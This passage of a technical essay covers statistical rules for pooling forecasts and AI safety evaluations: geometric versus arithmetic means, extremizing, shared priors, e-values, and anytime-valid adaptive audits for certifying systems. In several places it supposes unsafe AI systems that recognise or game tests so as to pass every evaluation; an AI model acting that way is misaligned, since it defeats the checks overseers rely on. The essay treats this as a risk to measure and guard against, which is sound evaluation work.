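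*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues against the geometric mean, first because it breaks the rules of probability. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen. One expert gives them probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, another gives 25%, 50% and 25%, and a third gives 25%, 25% and 50%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds gives each event a probability of about 32.5%, so the three pooled probabilities add up to only about 97%. Rescaling them would bring the total to 100%, but the first event's probability would then depend on whether anyone had asked about the other two.

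The essay also describes a case where averaging is plainly right. One expert has used all the available information well, the others have nothing to add, and nobody can tell which expert that is. This case is another mixture of the kind discussed earlier, and it is a counterexample to Dietrich and List's view that linear pooling can be justified as a fair procedure but not as a way of using evidence.

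Whether the arithmetic or geometric mean handles an outlier better depends on whether the outlier is well informed. In the discussion of the essay, one reader imagines ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say 1 in 100 million and the tenth says 1 in 10. The average is about 1 in 100, which makes the tickets look like a bargain, while the geometric mean of the odds is about 1 in 20 million. The reply uses the same ten numbers for a different question, whether you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence. Nine people guess from the length of the sequence, while the tenth looks it up and finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes Covid, so the tenth estimate deserves more weight. Because the numbers are the same in both examples, you can't tell from them alone whether to trust the outlier.

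The essay goes too far in claiming that averaging log odds is never correct. Tammet and colleagues' sources that doubled their log odds are one counterexample. In the discussion, a participant gave another by simulating experts who follow the same developing story but stop watching at different, unknown times. An extreme forecast is then more likely to come from an expert who watched longer, and averaging log odds did better than averaging probabilities over a wide range of settings. The essay's author agreed that the model was good. Sevilla, in turn, recommends averaging probabilities when the forecasts come from models with mutually exclusive assumptions. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about which mean to use by default, when nobody knows how the forecasts came about.

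### Extremizing

Both pools can be too timid if forecasters have different evidence. Extremizing tries to correct for this by pushing the pooled forecast further from a baseline, ideally the probability that forecasters started from before they looked at their own evidence. On the log-odds scale, with a baseline b and an extremizing factor d, the formula is

pooled log odds = b + d × (average log odds − b)

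A factor of 1 gives the ordinary logarithmic pool. A common choice for b is 0, which corresponds to even odds.

The choice of baseline can determine whether extremizing raises or lowers the pooled forecast. For the forecasts of 1%, 1% and 60%, the logarithmic pool was 5.1%. Extremizing by a factor of 1.41 lowers it to 2.0% if the baseline is 36%, but raises it to 9.7% if the baseline is 1%. In the second case, two forecasters have stayed at the baseline and the third has found a reason to go well above it.

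Neyman and Roughgarden derived a factor from theory in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021). For n forecasters it is

d = n × (√(3n² − 3n + 1) − 2)/(n² − n − 1)

The factor is 1.29 for two forecasters, 1.41 for three and 1.62 for ten, and it approaches √3 (about 1.73) as the number of forecasters grows. It gives the best worst-case guarantee of any rule of this linear form. In the worst case, an adversary chooses what each forecaster knows to make the rule perform as badly as possible.

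The adversary has to respect a condition called projective substitutes, which formalises the idea that each additional forecaster's information adds less than the last. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* explains that under this condition, averaging is substantially better than trusting a random expert, and extremizing the average away from a known prior improves the guarantee substantially further. Under a weaker version of diminishing returns, *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* shows that no rule can guarantee more than 1/n of the improvement available to somebody with all the information, which trusting a random expert already achieves. The proof uses secret sharing, a cryptographic technique that splits a message into pieces that reveal nothing until enough of them are put together.

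The theory is about estimating quantities with a squared-error penalty, and it was Sevilla who applied the factor to log odds. Neyman questioned what the baseline means in that setting and whether the guarantee measures what forecasters care about, and said that the factor should ultimately come from data. He also suspected that the right factor is smaller when forecasters agree closely, since they probably share more information.

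### Tests on forecasting data

Tammet and colleagues prove that with two forecasts, averaging them, taking the geometric mean of their odds and multiplying their odds always give answers on the same side of 50%. Counting correct yes/no calls therefore can't distinguish the rules, so tests need a score that depends on the size of the pooled probability. Most use the Brier score, which is the average squared error, or the average logarithmic penalty, and lower is better for both.

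Sevilla compared the rules on 899 resolved yes/no questions from Metaculus, a website where members of the public make forecasts. The table shows his results with equal weights and with more weight on recent forecasts. The logarithmic penalties use natural logarithms.

| Rule | Brier, equal weights | Log penalty, equal weights | Brier, recent forecasts favoured | Log penalty, recent forecasts favoured |
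|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 0.138 | 0.439 | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.418 | 0.121 | 0.381 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.410 | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Geometric mean, extremized from even odds | 0.126 | 0.393 | 0.111 | 0.351 |
| Geometric mean, extremized from 36% | 0.120 | 0.377 | 0.106 | 0.340 |

The geometric mean beat the arithmetic mean in every column. With recent forecasts favoured, the difference in the logarithmic penalty is 0.022 per question, which would leave the bettor from the earlier simulations with about nine times as much money after 100 questions if they used the geometric mean. The best result in the table somewhat overstates how well the method would have done in practice, because 36% was the proportion of these same questions that resolved "yes", which nobody could have known exactly in advance.

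The weights mattered more than the choice of mean. An average of probabilities that gave recent forecasts more weight scored 0.392, while a geometric mean with equal weights scored 0.410 (lower is better). Extremizing can also make up for the choice of mean. An extremized average of probabilities scored 0.355, better than the ordinary geometric mean's 0.370, although Sevilla had tuned the extremizing factor on the same questions.

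Extremizing too much can make forecasts worse. In another analyst's test on 847 Metaculus questions, extremizing by a factor of 2.5 raised the logarithmic penalty from about 0.370 to 0.386. Part of the benefit of extremizing on Metaculus may have come from forecasters who were underconfident before 2020 and later improved. On 330 more recent questions, the ordinary rules differed less, with penalties of 0.29 for the geometric mean, 0.294 for the median and 0.31 for the average.

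In the same analyst's larger test, the geometric mean of the probabilities of "yes", without rescaling, did slightly better than the geometric mean of odds (0.368 against 0.370). It gives a lower probability than the geometric mean of odds unless all forecasters agree, so its advantage probably came from offsetting Metaculus forecasters' tendency to overestimate the chance of "yes". The advantage disappeared when Sevilla repeated the test.

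Results from other groups are mixed. Using forecasts from 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions, Satopää and colleagues (2014) found that the geometric mean of odds beat both the average and the median, and that extremizing improved it further. The two means performed about equally well in an experiment by Seaver (1978), in which 11 groups of four people answered 100 trivia questions. Those forecasts were all between 5% and 95%, where the means rarely differ much. In Sevilla's simulations, the pooled probabilities typically differed by at most 3 percentage points when the individual forecasts were between 10% and 90%, but by up to 18 points when the forecasts ranged from 0.7% to 99.2%.

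*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) combines forecasts from language models. It mainly uses linear and log-odds pooling, learns the coefficients of both from past forecasts, and compares them with fixed rules. Learned coefficients let each model's influence depend on which other models are in the group, which seems sensible given how much the weights mattered on Metaculus.

Pooling does not always help, whichever mean people use, because averaging a strong source with a weaker one can give a less accurate result than the strong source alone. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), people and language models ranked new ventures before anyone knew how well the ventures would do. Combining the rankings rarely beat the best single evaluator. The best human's ranking combined with that of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.67 with the outcomes, which was lower than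 the model achieved alone. The study combined rankings by several methods but did not compare the two means.

### Removing a shared prior

A forecast is a posterior probability, so it combines the forecaster's evidence with their prior, while a likelihood ratio contains only the evidence. If several forecasters start from the same prior, multiplying their odds counts that prior once for each forecaster.

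The correction is to divide by the prior odds until only one copy is left. Tammet and colleagues give the formula for two sources, and for n conditionally independent sources it becomes

pooled odds = (odds1 × odds2 × … × oddsn)/(prior odds)^(n − 1)

Suppose a different evaluator handles each of the earlier results, with likelihood ratios of 0.1, 0.2 and 1.6, and all three start with a 20% probability that the system is unsafe (odds of 0.25). Their posterior odds are 0.025, 0.05 and 0.4, so they report probabilities of 2.4%, 4.8% and 28.6%. Multiplying the three odds gives 0.0005, or a 0.05% chance that the system is unsafe, but this counts the prior three times. Dividing by 0.25² corrects for that and gives 0.008, or 0.8%, the same as the product rule gave before. Without the correction, the odds that the system is unsafe are 16 times too low. If the shared prior had been above 50%, the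 same mistake would have made them too high.

The same reports can imply a pooled probability above or below them, depending on where the experts started. In an example from *Average probabilities, not log odds*, two experts with independent evidence both report 25%. If they started at 50%, each found evidence against the claim, and the pooled probability is 10%. If they started at 10%, each found evidence for it, and the pooled probability is 50%.

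With ten experts instead of two, the pooled probability would be about 0.002% in the first case and 99.98% in the second. This helps to explain a theorem in *Robust forecast aggregation*. When many experts have independent evidence of the same kind and the aggregator doesn't know how they arrived at their forecasts, no rule has a better worst case in the long run than always forecasting 50%.

If the evaluators start from different priors, the reviewer should divide each one's posterior odds by their own prior odds to recover the likelihood ratios, then apply these to a single prior. Suppose one evaluator starts at a 20% probability that the system is unsafe, another starts at 50%, and both end at 10%. Their likelihood ratios are 0.44 and 0.11, so the second found much stronger evidence of safety, although both report the same probability. For the group's own prior, Dietrich and List suggest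 the geometric mean of the individual priors, on the grounds that these rest on shared background information. In this example, that gives prior odds of 0.5, and multiplying by both likelihood ratios gives a final probability of 2.4%.

This correction is impossible if an evaluator publishes only a final probability, so safety reports should include either the likelihood ratio or the prior. The correction removes only the extra copies of the prior, so the evaluators' results would still overlap if they shared a grader or a data set.

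### Why averaging forecasters is a poor guide to averaging evaluations

The geometric mean needs no correction for a shared prior, because its exponents add up to 1. Taking the geometric mean of the evaluators' forecasts, expressed as posterior odds, therefore gives the same result as multiplying the prior odds by the geometric mean of their likelihood ratios. For the three evaluators, the prior odds are 0.25 and the geometric mean of the likelihood ratios is 0.317, so the geometric mean of the posterior odds is 0.079.

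As the Cambridge example showed, averaging probabilities differs from averaging likelihood ratios. The next table shows how the difference depends on the shared prior for three evaluators with likelihood ratios of 0.1, 0.2 and 1.6. The last column gives the likelihood ratio that would take the prior to the average of their posterior probabilities.

| Shared prior probability that the system is unsafe | Average of the three posteriors | Implied likelihood ratio |
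|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.63% | 0.63 |
| 20% | 11.9% | 0.54 |
| 50% | 29.1% | 0.41 |
| 80% | 53.2% | 0.28 |

The arithmetic mean of the likelihood ratios is 0.633 whatever the prior. Averaging probabilities gives a similar result only when the prior is very low. At a prior of 80%, averaging probabilities is even less cautious than using the geometric mean, which is 0.317. The Metaculus results for averaged probabilities are therefore not a test of the arithmetic mean of likelihood ratios.

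The forecasting studies do test the geometric mean, but on a different kind of evidence. People who forecast the same public question read much of the same news, so much of their disagreement is about how to interpret it, and averaging cancels some of their individual errors. The test scores suggest how much their evidence overlaps. With equal weights, the best constant extremizing factor in Sevilla's data was about 1.5, and a typical question in the similar set of 847 questions had 78 forecasters. In the equal-correlation formula derived earlier, a factor of 1.5 means that 78 forecasters had about as much evidence as 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.66. This estimate is rough because underconfident forecasters would also produce a factor above 1.

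Separate evaluations may overlap far less. Ten conditionally independent evaluations would need a factor of ten, which turns the geometric mean back into the product. If the three evaluations in the example are independent and a reviewer uses Metaculus's factor of 1.5, the pooled ratio is 0.18 instead of 0.032, and the probability that the system is unsafe is 4.3% instead of 0.8%. The reviewer can't easily use the forecasters' method to find a better factor, because it requires hundreds of questions with known answers, and few AI systems get a definitive verdict of safe or unsafe.

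The forecasting results are more useful for a panel of reviewers who have all read the same evaluation reports, because those reviewers are in much the same position as the Metaculus forecasters. The results support the earlier advice to take the geometric mean when analysts disagree about the same evidence, but each reviewer still has to combine the separate evaluation results before giving an opinion.

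## Unknown dependence: rules that limit false certification

A safety reviewer may have only a few evaluations and no data on how their errors are related. If the reviewer knows how each evaluation behaves on its own, some rules still guarantee a limit on how often a procedure certifies unsafe systems, or on how high the pooled likelihood ratio can be after a series of passes.

### From likelihood ratios to e-values

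An e-value is a statistic that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2025) explains it as a bet against the hypothesis. A sceptic pays one dollar before seeing the results and gets back E dollars, where E is the e-value. If the hypothesis is true, the sceptic can't expect to profit, so a large payout is evidence against it.

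If the hypothesis is true, an e-value E reaches 1/ε with probability at most ε. This follows from Markov's inequality. If E reaches 1/ε with probability p, its expected value is at least p × 1/ε, because E is never negative. The expected value is at most 1, so p is at most ε.

To limit false certification, the hypothesis under test has to be "unsafe", and the e-value is then 1/Λ. Its expected value for an unsafe system is the sum, over all possible results, of

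P(result if unsafe) × P(result if safe)/P(result if unsafe)

The first and last terms cancel, leaving the probabilities of the results for a safe system, which add up to at most 1. For example, if an evaluation comes out clean for 20% of unsafe systems and 80% of safe ones, 1/Λ is 4 for a clean result and 0.25 for a failure. The expected e-value for an unsafe system is then 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 1.

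Λ is an e-value for the hypothesis "safe", so using it would limit false alarms rather than false certification. The direction of the ratio also affects the arithmetic mean, as seen earlier with the inverted ratios.

If the reviewer wants to certify at most 5% of unsafe systems, ε is 0.05 and the combined e-value has to reach 20. For a single evaluation, this means a likelihood ratio of 0.05 or less.

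### When "unsafe" covers many systems

Unsafe systems misbehave at different rates. For the 5% limit to hold for all of them, the e-value's expected value must be at most 1 for each one.

With a benchmark, this is easy to arrange. Each clean answer multiplies the e-value by (1 − q0)/(1 − q1), and each harmful one multiplies it by q0/q1, which is less than 1. If "unsafe" means a harm rate of at least 1%, the reviewer should set q1 to 0.01. Systems with higher harm rates have even lower expected e-values, because more of their answers reduce the e-value.

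Setting q1 too high breaks the guarantee. Suppose the reviewer uses a q1 of 0.02 and a lower rate of 0.005 on 520 independent prompts. The e-value then reaches 20 if three or fewer answers are harmful, which happens 24% of the time for a system with a harm rate of 1%. With the correct q1 of 0.01, 520 clean answers give an e-value of only 13.7, so the reviewer would need a longer test to reach 20.

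For more complicated hypotheses, Ramdas and Wang describe universal inference, which here divides the probability of the results under a safe system by their highest probability under any unsafe system. That denominator is at least as large as the one for the actual unsafe system, so the e-value can only be too low. The method is simple but inefficient, and they prove that a better e-value always exists for a given alternative.

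No e-value can distinguish an unsafe system from a safe one if both behave identically under test. If the expected e-value is at most 1 for the unsafe system, it is also at most 1 for the safe one, so the reviewer could certify the safe system no more than 5% of the time either.

A reviewer could instead assume, as in the earlier example, that 10% of unsafe systems game every test. The e-value after 500 passes is then 1/0.106, or 9.4, and no number of further passes can raise it above 10. Even if a looser limit allowed certification at 9.4, the limit would hold only on average over the assumed mixture of unsafe systems, because the ones that game the tests would pass every time.

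### Averaging works under any dependence

The arithmetic mean of several e-values is itself an e-value, however they depend on each other. The expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values, so if three e-values each have an expected value of at most 1, their mean does too. *E-values* (Vovk and Wang, 2020) suggests this rule for several analyses of the same public dataset, where the e-values cannot be independent.

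In the running example, the ratios of 0.1, 0.2 and 1.6 become e-values of 10, 5 and 0.625. Their mean is 5.2, well below 20, so the reviewer can't certify the system.

Vovk and Wang prove that when the dependence is unknown, no symmetric rule (one where the order of the evaluations doesn't matter) can do better than the arithmetic mean. Whenever a symmetric rule that is valid under any dependence gives a combined e-value above 1, the arithmetic mean is at least as large. They call this essential domination.

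The proof constructs a bad case. Suppose a symmetric rule gives 8 for the values 10, 5 and 0.625. Suppose also that, for unsafe systems, the three evaluations return these values in a random order with probability 1/5.2, and otherwise all return 0. Each evaluation then has an expected value of 5.2 × 1/5.2 = 1, so each is a valid e-value. But the proposed rule has an expected value of at least 8/5.2, or about 1.5, so it breaks the guarantee. The arithmetic mean has an expected value of exactly 1.

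Ramdas and Wang extend the result to rules that treat evaluations differently. The best of these are weighted averages of the e-values and the constant 1, with weights fixed in advance. No weighted average of 10, 5, 0.625 and 1 can exceed 10, so certification is impossible with these values unless we assume something about dependence. Without such an assumption, at least one evaluation has to reach 20 by itself.

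The reviewer can't choose the weights after seeing the results. Suppose that, for an unsafe system, each of three evaluations gives a likelihood ratio of 20 with probability 5% and 0 otherwise, and no two give 20 together. A reviewer who then put all the weight on the largest ratio would certify this system 15% of the time.

The geometric mean of e-values is also valid under any dependence, because it never exceeds their arithmetic mean. For the same reason, it is weaker and can't certify a system that the arithmetic mean wouldn't. In the example, the geometric mean is 3.15. The arithmetic mean of the original likelihood ratios is 0.633, which corresponds to an e-value of 1.58, so using it also keeps false certification within the limit but is weaker still.

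### When multiplying is allowed

If the e-values are independent for unsafe systems, the expected value of their product equals the product of their expected values, which is at most 1. In the running example the product is 31, so a reviewer who can justify independence may certify the system.

This condition is weaker than the one for a correct posterior probability, which also requires evaluation results to be independent among safe systems. Dependence among safe systems' results affects how often those systems get certified but can't raise the rate of false certification.

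| Rule | Combined e-value | Reaches 20? | Dependence allowed among unsafe systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 3.15 | No | Any |
| Arithmetic mean | 5.2 | No | Any |
| Average of the products of pairs | 19.8 | No | Independent or sequential |
| Product | 31 | Yes | Independent or sequential |

The third rule multiplies the e-values in each pair and averages the results, (50 + 6.25 + 3.125)/3. It is less sensitive than the product to a single very low e-value.

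"Sequential" is a weaker condition than independence. *Merging sequential e-values via martingales* (Vovk and Wang, 2022) defines e-values as sequential if each has an expected value of at most 1 given all the earlier ones. A red team can therefore use earlier results to plan its next attack and still multiply the e-values. But it has to calculate the new e-value for unsafe systems that would have produced those earlier results. If the systems that survived the first attack are mostly ones that recognise tests, the relevant q1 for the second attack is much lower than the rate measured on fresh reference models.

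Multiplying without this condition can greatly increase the rate of false certification. Suppose a safe system always passes an evaluation and an unsafe one passes 20% of the time. The e-value is 5 for a pass and 0 for a failure, so its expected value for an unsafe system is 0.2 × 5 = 1. Now suppose a reviewer mistakes three reports of the same run for three independent evaluations. If the system passed, the product is 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, far above the threshold of 20, and the system is certified. An unsafe system passes 20% of the time, so the rate of false certification is 20% instead of the intended 5%. The arithmetic mean is still 5, which is too low to certify the system.

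If the three evaluations really had been independent, an unsafe system would have passed all of them only 0.8% of the time.

A reviewer who knows that some groups of related evaluations are independent of each other for unsafe systems can average the e-values within each group and multiply the averages. If the evaluations with e-values of 10 and 5 share a grader, this gives 7.5 × 0.625, or 4.7. If the evaluations with e-values of 5 and 0.625 share a grader instead, it gives 10 × 2.8, or 28, which is enough to certify. The reviewer should choose the groups before seeing the results, since the grouping can determine whether the system is certified.

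Averaging loses much of the evidence when there are many observations and each is weak. In one of Vovk and Wang's simulations, each of 10,000 independent observations comes from a normal distribution with mean −0.1, and the hypothesis under test is that the mean is 0. A single observation provides very little evidence about which mean is correct. The product of the e-values has a median of about 5 × 10²¹, but their arithmetic mean settles at about 1.01, however many observations there are.

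### The worst case when every result is a pass

A reviewer may want to know how likely this particular system is to be unsafe, rather than how often the procedure goes wrong. If safe systems always pass, even unknown dependence leaves a useful answer. As in the example of systems that game tests, the likelihood ratio of one or more passes is then just the probability that an unsafe system gets them all. An unsafe system can't pass all the evaluations more often than it passes the most difficult one, so

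pooled Λ ≤ the smallest of Λ1, Λ2, …, Λn

If two passes have ratios of 0.1 and 0.2, the pooled ratio is at most 0.1. It equals 0.1 if every unsafe system that passes the harder evaluation also passes the easier one. It is 0.02 if the evaluations are independent, and 0 if no unsafe system passes both.

The geometric mean is 0.14 and the arithmetic mean is 0.15, so both are more cautious here than any possible dependence could justify. For the reviewer who started with a 20% probability that the system is unsafe, the final probability is 2.4% in the worst case, 3.4% with the geometric mean and 3.6% with the arithmetic mean.

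*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed framework for deciding whether to deploy AI systems, applies the same bounds, known as Fréchet bounds, to safeguards. If one safeguard fails with probability 0.1 and another with probability 0.2, the chance that both fail is between 0 and 0.1. The framework uses these bounds unless a test with both safeguards degraded has shown that they are independent. Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has validated the framework empirically, though the bounds are established mathematics.

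The numbers match because an evaluation that an unsafe system passes is much like a safeguard that has failed. But R-BED bounds the chance of a joint failure, which is a likelihood ratio only if safe systems always pass.

If safe systems sometimes fail, the bound gets weaker with each added evaluation. Suppose 20% of unsafe systems and 80% of safe ones pass each evaluation. A single pass then gives a ratio of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. With two evaluations, at most 20% of unsafe systems and at least 60% of safe ones pass both, so the pooled ratio is at most 0.2/0.6, or 0.33. The bound rises to 0.5 with three evaluations and to 1 with four.

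With five evaluations there is no bound. Each safe system might fail exactly one of the five, with a different fifth of the systems failing each evaluation, so that no safe system has five clean results. This case is extreme, but a reviewer who knows nothing about dependence in either group can't rule it out, and so can't conclude anything from five clean results of this kind.

### Why the two guarantees differ

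The passes at 0.1 and 0.2 correspond to e-values of 10 and 5. Their mean is 7.5, which is equivalent to a likelihood ratio of 0.13. The worst-case bound for the same passes is 0.1.

The e-value rule gives a weaker result than the worst-case bound because it must also cover cases where the system passes one evaluation and fails the other, while the bound applies only when the system passes both. The difference disappears if the reviewer decides in advance to put all the weight on the stronger evaluation, since a pass then gives an e-value of 10.

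A limit on false certification also doesn't by itself limit the share of certified systems that are unsafe. Suppose 800 out of 1,000 systems are unsafe, and the procedure certifies 5% of these and half of the safe ones. It certifies 40 unsafe systems and 100 safe ones, so 29% of the certified systems are unsafe, even though the procedure meets a 5% limit on false certification. To get the probability that a particular system is unsafe, the reviewer still needs prior odds and a pooled likelihood ratio.

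The two approaches can even lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose two evaluations have likelihood ratios of 0.01 and 1,000. The e-values are 100 and 0.001, and their mean of 50 is enough to certify the system. But if the evaluations are independent, the pooled ratio is 10, which is evidence that the system is unsafe. The 5% limit still holds across all unsafe systems, but relying on it for this one would be reckless. The geometric mean of the e-values is 0.32, which wouldn't certify the system, so this weaker rule has some appeal when one evaluation strongly suggests that a system is unsafe. A reviewer who uses the arithmetic mean could get the same protection by refusing to certify any system with such a result, because an extra condition can only reduce false certification.

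### Covariance intersection

Engineers have a similar problem when two sensors estimate the position of the same object and their errors may be correlated. One standard solution is covariance intersection, a form of geometric pooling.

Suppose the sensors report positions a and b, with error variances A and B. If the errors were independent, the engineer would add the precisions, 1/A and 1/B. Covariance intersection takes a weighted average of them instead:

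1/P = w/A + (1 − w)/B

Here P is the variance of the combined estimate, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. The estimate is P × [wa/A + (1 − w)b/B]. Raising a normal distribution to the power w multiplies its precision by w, and multiplying two normal distributions adds their precisions. The result is therefore the logarithmic pool of the two sensors' distributions.

If A and B don't understate the two sensors' error variances, the method's reported variance P doesn't understate the variance of the combined error. The combined error has its largest standard deviation, P × [w/√A + (1 − w)/√B], when the sensors' errors are perfectly correlated. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so the square of the bracket is at most w/A + (1 − w)/B, which is 1/P. The true variance is therefore at most P² × 1/P = P.

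If both sensors have a variance of 4, covariance intersection gives a combined variance of 4, while treating them as independent gives 2. The method is more useful in two dimensions. If one sensor has variances of 1 from east to west and 9 from north to south, and the other has the reverse, weighting them equally gives a variance of 1.8 in both directions.

This guarantee concerns the size of an estimation error and doesn't carry over to likelihood ratios. For the two passes above, the geometric mean was more cautious than the worst case. In the earlier example of two benchmarks with a shared grader that might not work, the geometric mean became too lenient when the example was extended to many benchmarks. For ten clean results, the pooled ratio was 0.51 but the geometric mean was 0.34. The success of covariance intersection in engineering is therefore no reason to think the geometric mean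 is safe for evaluations with unknown dependence.

### Stopping when the evidence looks good

Developers rarely fix the number of evaluations in advance. They decide whether to run more after seeing the results so far. This undermines p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the hypothesis were true, and that probability depends on when the tester would have stopped.

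Ramdas and Wang give the example of eight coin tosses in which only the third was tails. If the plan was to toss eight times, the p-value for a fair coin is 0.035. If the plan was to continue until there were five heads in a row, it is 0.078. Someone who has the data but not the plan can't tell which p-value is correct. The e-value for a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, against a fair one, is 8.5 under either plan.

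The product of sequential e-values keeps its guarantee at any stopping point. By Ville's inequality, if the system is unsafe, the probability that the running product ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. A developer can therefore check the product after every evaluation, stop as soon as it reaches 20, or run another evaluation if it has only reached 12. A second laboratory can also take over and multiply the first laboratory's product by its e-values, even if it joined only because the early results looked promising.

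Every result has to go into the combination, including the unfavourable ones. Ramdas and Wang warn that no statistical method based only on the reported data can work if somebody has removed the first few failures or reported only the best of several batches.

Reviewers can't safely stop early based on the running average of the e-values. Suppose that, for an unsafe system, the first evaluation gives 20 with probability 5%, the second gives 40 with probability 2.5%, the values are otherwise 0, and the two never give a high value together. A reviewer who always waits for both results certifies this system 2.5% of the time, because a 20 and a 0 average only 10. One who stops whenever the running average reaches 20 certifies it 7.5% of the time. If the pattern continues for ten evaluations, with the k-th giving 20k with probability 5%/k, the rate is almost 15%. Even if the first two evaluations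 were independent, they would give a rate of 7.4%. A reviewer who averages e-values should therefore fix the number of evaluations beforehand. If the e-values are sequential, the reviewer can then still stop early by counting each remaining planned evaluation as 1, a version of the average that Vovk and Wang show to be valid at any stopping point. With two evaluations planned, a first result of 20 would count as (20 + 1)/2, or 10.5, which is not enough to certify.

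### Adaptive audits of AI systems

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) applies these methods to audits in which the auditor chooses each test case based on earlier results. The auditor is looking for a failure mode, defined as a sufficiently common group of inputs on which the system's average score is below a set threshold.

The audit tests two hypotheses at once. The "model's null" is that no failure mode exists, and rejecting it means the system has failed. The "auditor's null" is that by the end of a fixed budget, the auditor will have settled on groups of inputs where the system performs below the threshold. Rejecting that null means the system has passed.

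Each answer changes a running product of likelihood ratios. Suppose the threshold is 83% accuracy, and the auditor bets that the true accuracy on some group is 73%. A wrong answer multiplies the evidence of failure by 0.27/0.17, or 1.59, and a right one multiplies it by 0.73/0.83, or 0.88. Seven wrong answers in a row bring the product to at least 20. To pass the system, the auditor might bet on 93% instead. Each right answer multiplies the evidence for passing by 1.12, so reaching 20 takes 27 right answers in a row.

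The best version of the method also adjusts the accuracy used for its bets as results come in, and allows for the auditor needing time to find a failure mode. To account for that time, it calculates a separate product for every possible starting point and takes a weighted sum, with weights that add up to at most 1 at any time. This combines the two main rules by multiplying over successive answers and averaging over the unknown starting point.

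In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues simulated AI systems answering difficult science questions. Some of the systems had a weakness in chemistry and the others had none. The best method detected the weaknesses more often than the other adaptive methods. An auditor who already knew where the weakness was could finish in as few as 15 to 25 observations. No method detected a weakness in a system that had none.

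A second experiment used a language-model system that extracts information about patients' circumstances, such as their housing, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but its accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without access to the category labels, and generally reached a verdict with fewer annotations than auditors with a fixed plan.

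The guarantee for passing a system is more limited than the guarantee for failing it. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test of the auditor's null can be useful before the budget has run out, since an adaptive auditor could still find a failure mode later. After that point, the 5% limit covers an auditor who has found a failure mode and gets a lucky run of good answers from it, but not one who never finds it.

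In the science experiment, auditors with fixed sampling plans often passed systems that had a weakness. Those passes were statistically correct, because the systems had passed the audits they were given, but they weren't evidence that the systems were sound. A pass rules out failure modes only in the limit of a very large budget, and only if the auditor's strategy is certain to eventually find one if it exists. The statistical method can account for every choice the auditor makes, but it can't compensate for an auditor who doesn't test where the weaknesses are.

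## How the combining rule changes the decision to call a system safe

The 1/ε threshold for e-values limits how often a reviewer certifies unsafe systems, but it does not account for the consequences of a mistake. A decision about one system depends on the harm from releasing it if it is unsafe and the loss from holding it back if it is safe. Together with the prior odds, the harm and the loss determine the decision threshold τ, the largest pooled likelihood ratio at which the reviewer should call the system safe. Two reviewers who agree on τ and on every evaluation result can still reach opposite verdicts if they combine the results differently.

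### Where the threshold comes from

Let L be the cost of deploying an unsafe system divided by the cost of needlessly delaying a safe one. If a needless delay costs 1, releasing the system has an expected cost of L × P(unsafe), and delaying it has an expected cost of P(safe). Kaur derives the threshold from the rule that minimises expected cost, which is to release the system when

L × P(unsafe) ≤ P(safe)

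Dividing both sides by L × P(safe) turns this into a condition on the odds, which must be at most 1/L. The odds after the evaluations are the pooled likelihood ratio times the prior odds, so the condition becomes

pooled Λ ≤ τ = 1/(L × prior odds)

The derivation assumes that correct decisions cause no loss. If delaying an unsafe system also causes a loss, L should compare the extra loss from releasing an unsafe system rather than delaying it with the extra loss from delaying a safe system rather than releasing it.

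For the reviewer with prior odds of 0.25, an L of 10 gives a τ of 1/(10 × 0.25) = 0.4, so the reviewer would release the system if the final probability that it is unsafe is at most 9.1%. If L is 40, τ is 0.1 and the highest acceptable probability is 2.4%. If L is 4, τ is 1, and this reviewer would release the system without running any evaluations.

### Different verdicts on the same three results

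The table applies these thresholds to the ratios 0.1, 0.2 and 1.6. The last column gives the largest L at which the reviewer should still release the system, calculated as 4 divided by the pooled ratio.

| Rule | Pooled likelihood ratio | L = 10 (τ = 0.4) | L = 40 (τ = 0.1) | Largest L for release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.032 | Release | Release | 125 |
| Arithmetic mean of the inverted ratios, converted back | 0.192 | Release | Delay | 20.8 |
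| Geometric mean | 0.317 | Release | Delay | 12.6 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.633 | Delay | Delay | 6.3 |

The product and the arithmetic mean therefore give different verdicts whenever L is between 6.3 and 125. At L = 10, inverting the ratios before averaging them also reverses the verdict, so anyone who uses an arithmetic mean should have to justify whether they average the ratios or their inverses.

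Under the arithmetic mean, the third evaluation's ratio of 1.6 blocks the release at L = 10 whatever the other two ratios are. Even if both were 0, which would completely rule out an unsafe system, the mean would be 1.6/3, or 0.53. But a developer could get the release approved by adding three evaluations with ratios of 0.1 to the original three results, which would lower the mean to 0.37. If the new evaluations test places where the fault could not be, they should have no weight and the system should still fail.

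The decision depends only on pooled Λ × prior odds × L, so replacing the product with the arithmetic mean has the same effect here as making L twenty times larger. A reviewer who averages independent results out of caution is in effect treating an unsafe release as twenty times worse than they said it was. If it is that bad, they should raise L openly so that others can dispute the figure.

Averaging is more defensible when the reviewer doubts that the evaluations are independent, but that doubt can also go into the calculation. Suppose an unsafe system might do badly in all three evaluations, which makes the product right, or in only one of them, which makes the arithmetic mean right. If the second possibility has probability w for an unsafe system, the pooled ratio is

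(1 − w) × 0.032 + w × 0.633

At L = 10, the reviewer should release the system if w is at most 0.61. At L = 40, w must be at most 0.11, so the reviewer has to be at least 89% sure that an unsafe system would have done badly in all three evaluations. If the reviewer is worried about correlated errors instead, then under the discount formula they should release the system at L = 40 for correlations up to about 0.25, and at L = 10 for any correlation from 0 to 1.

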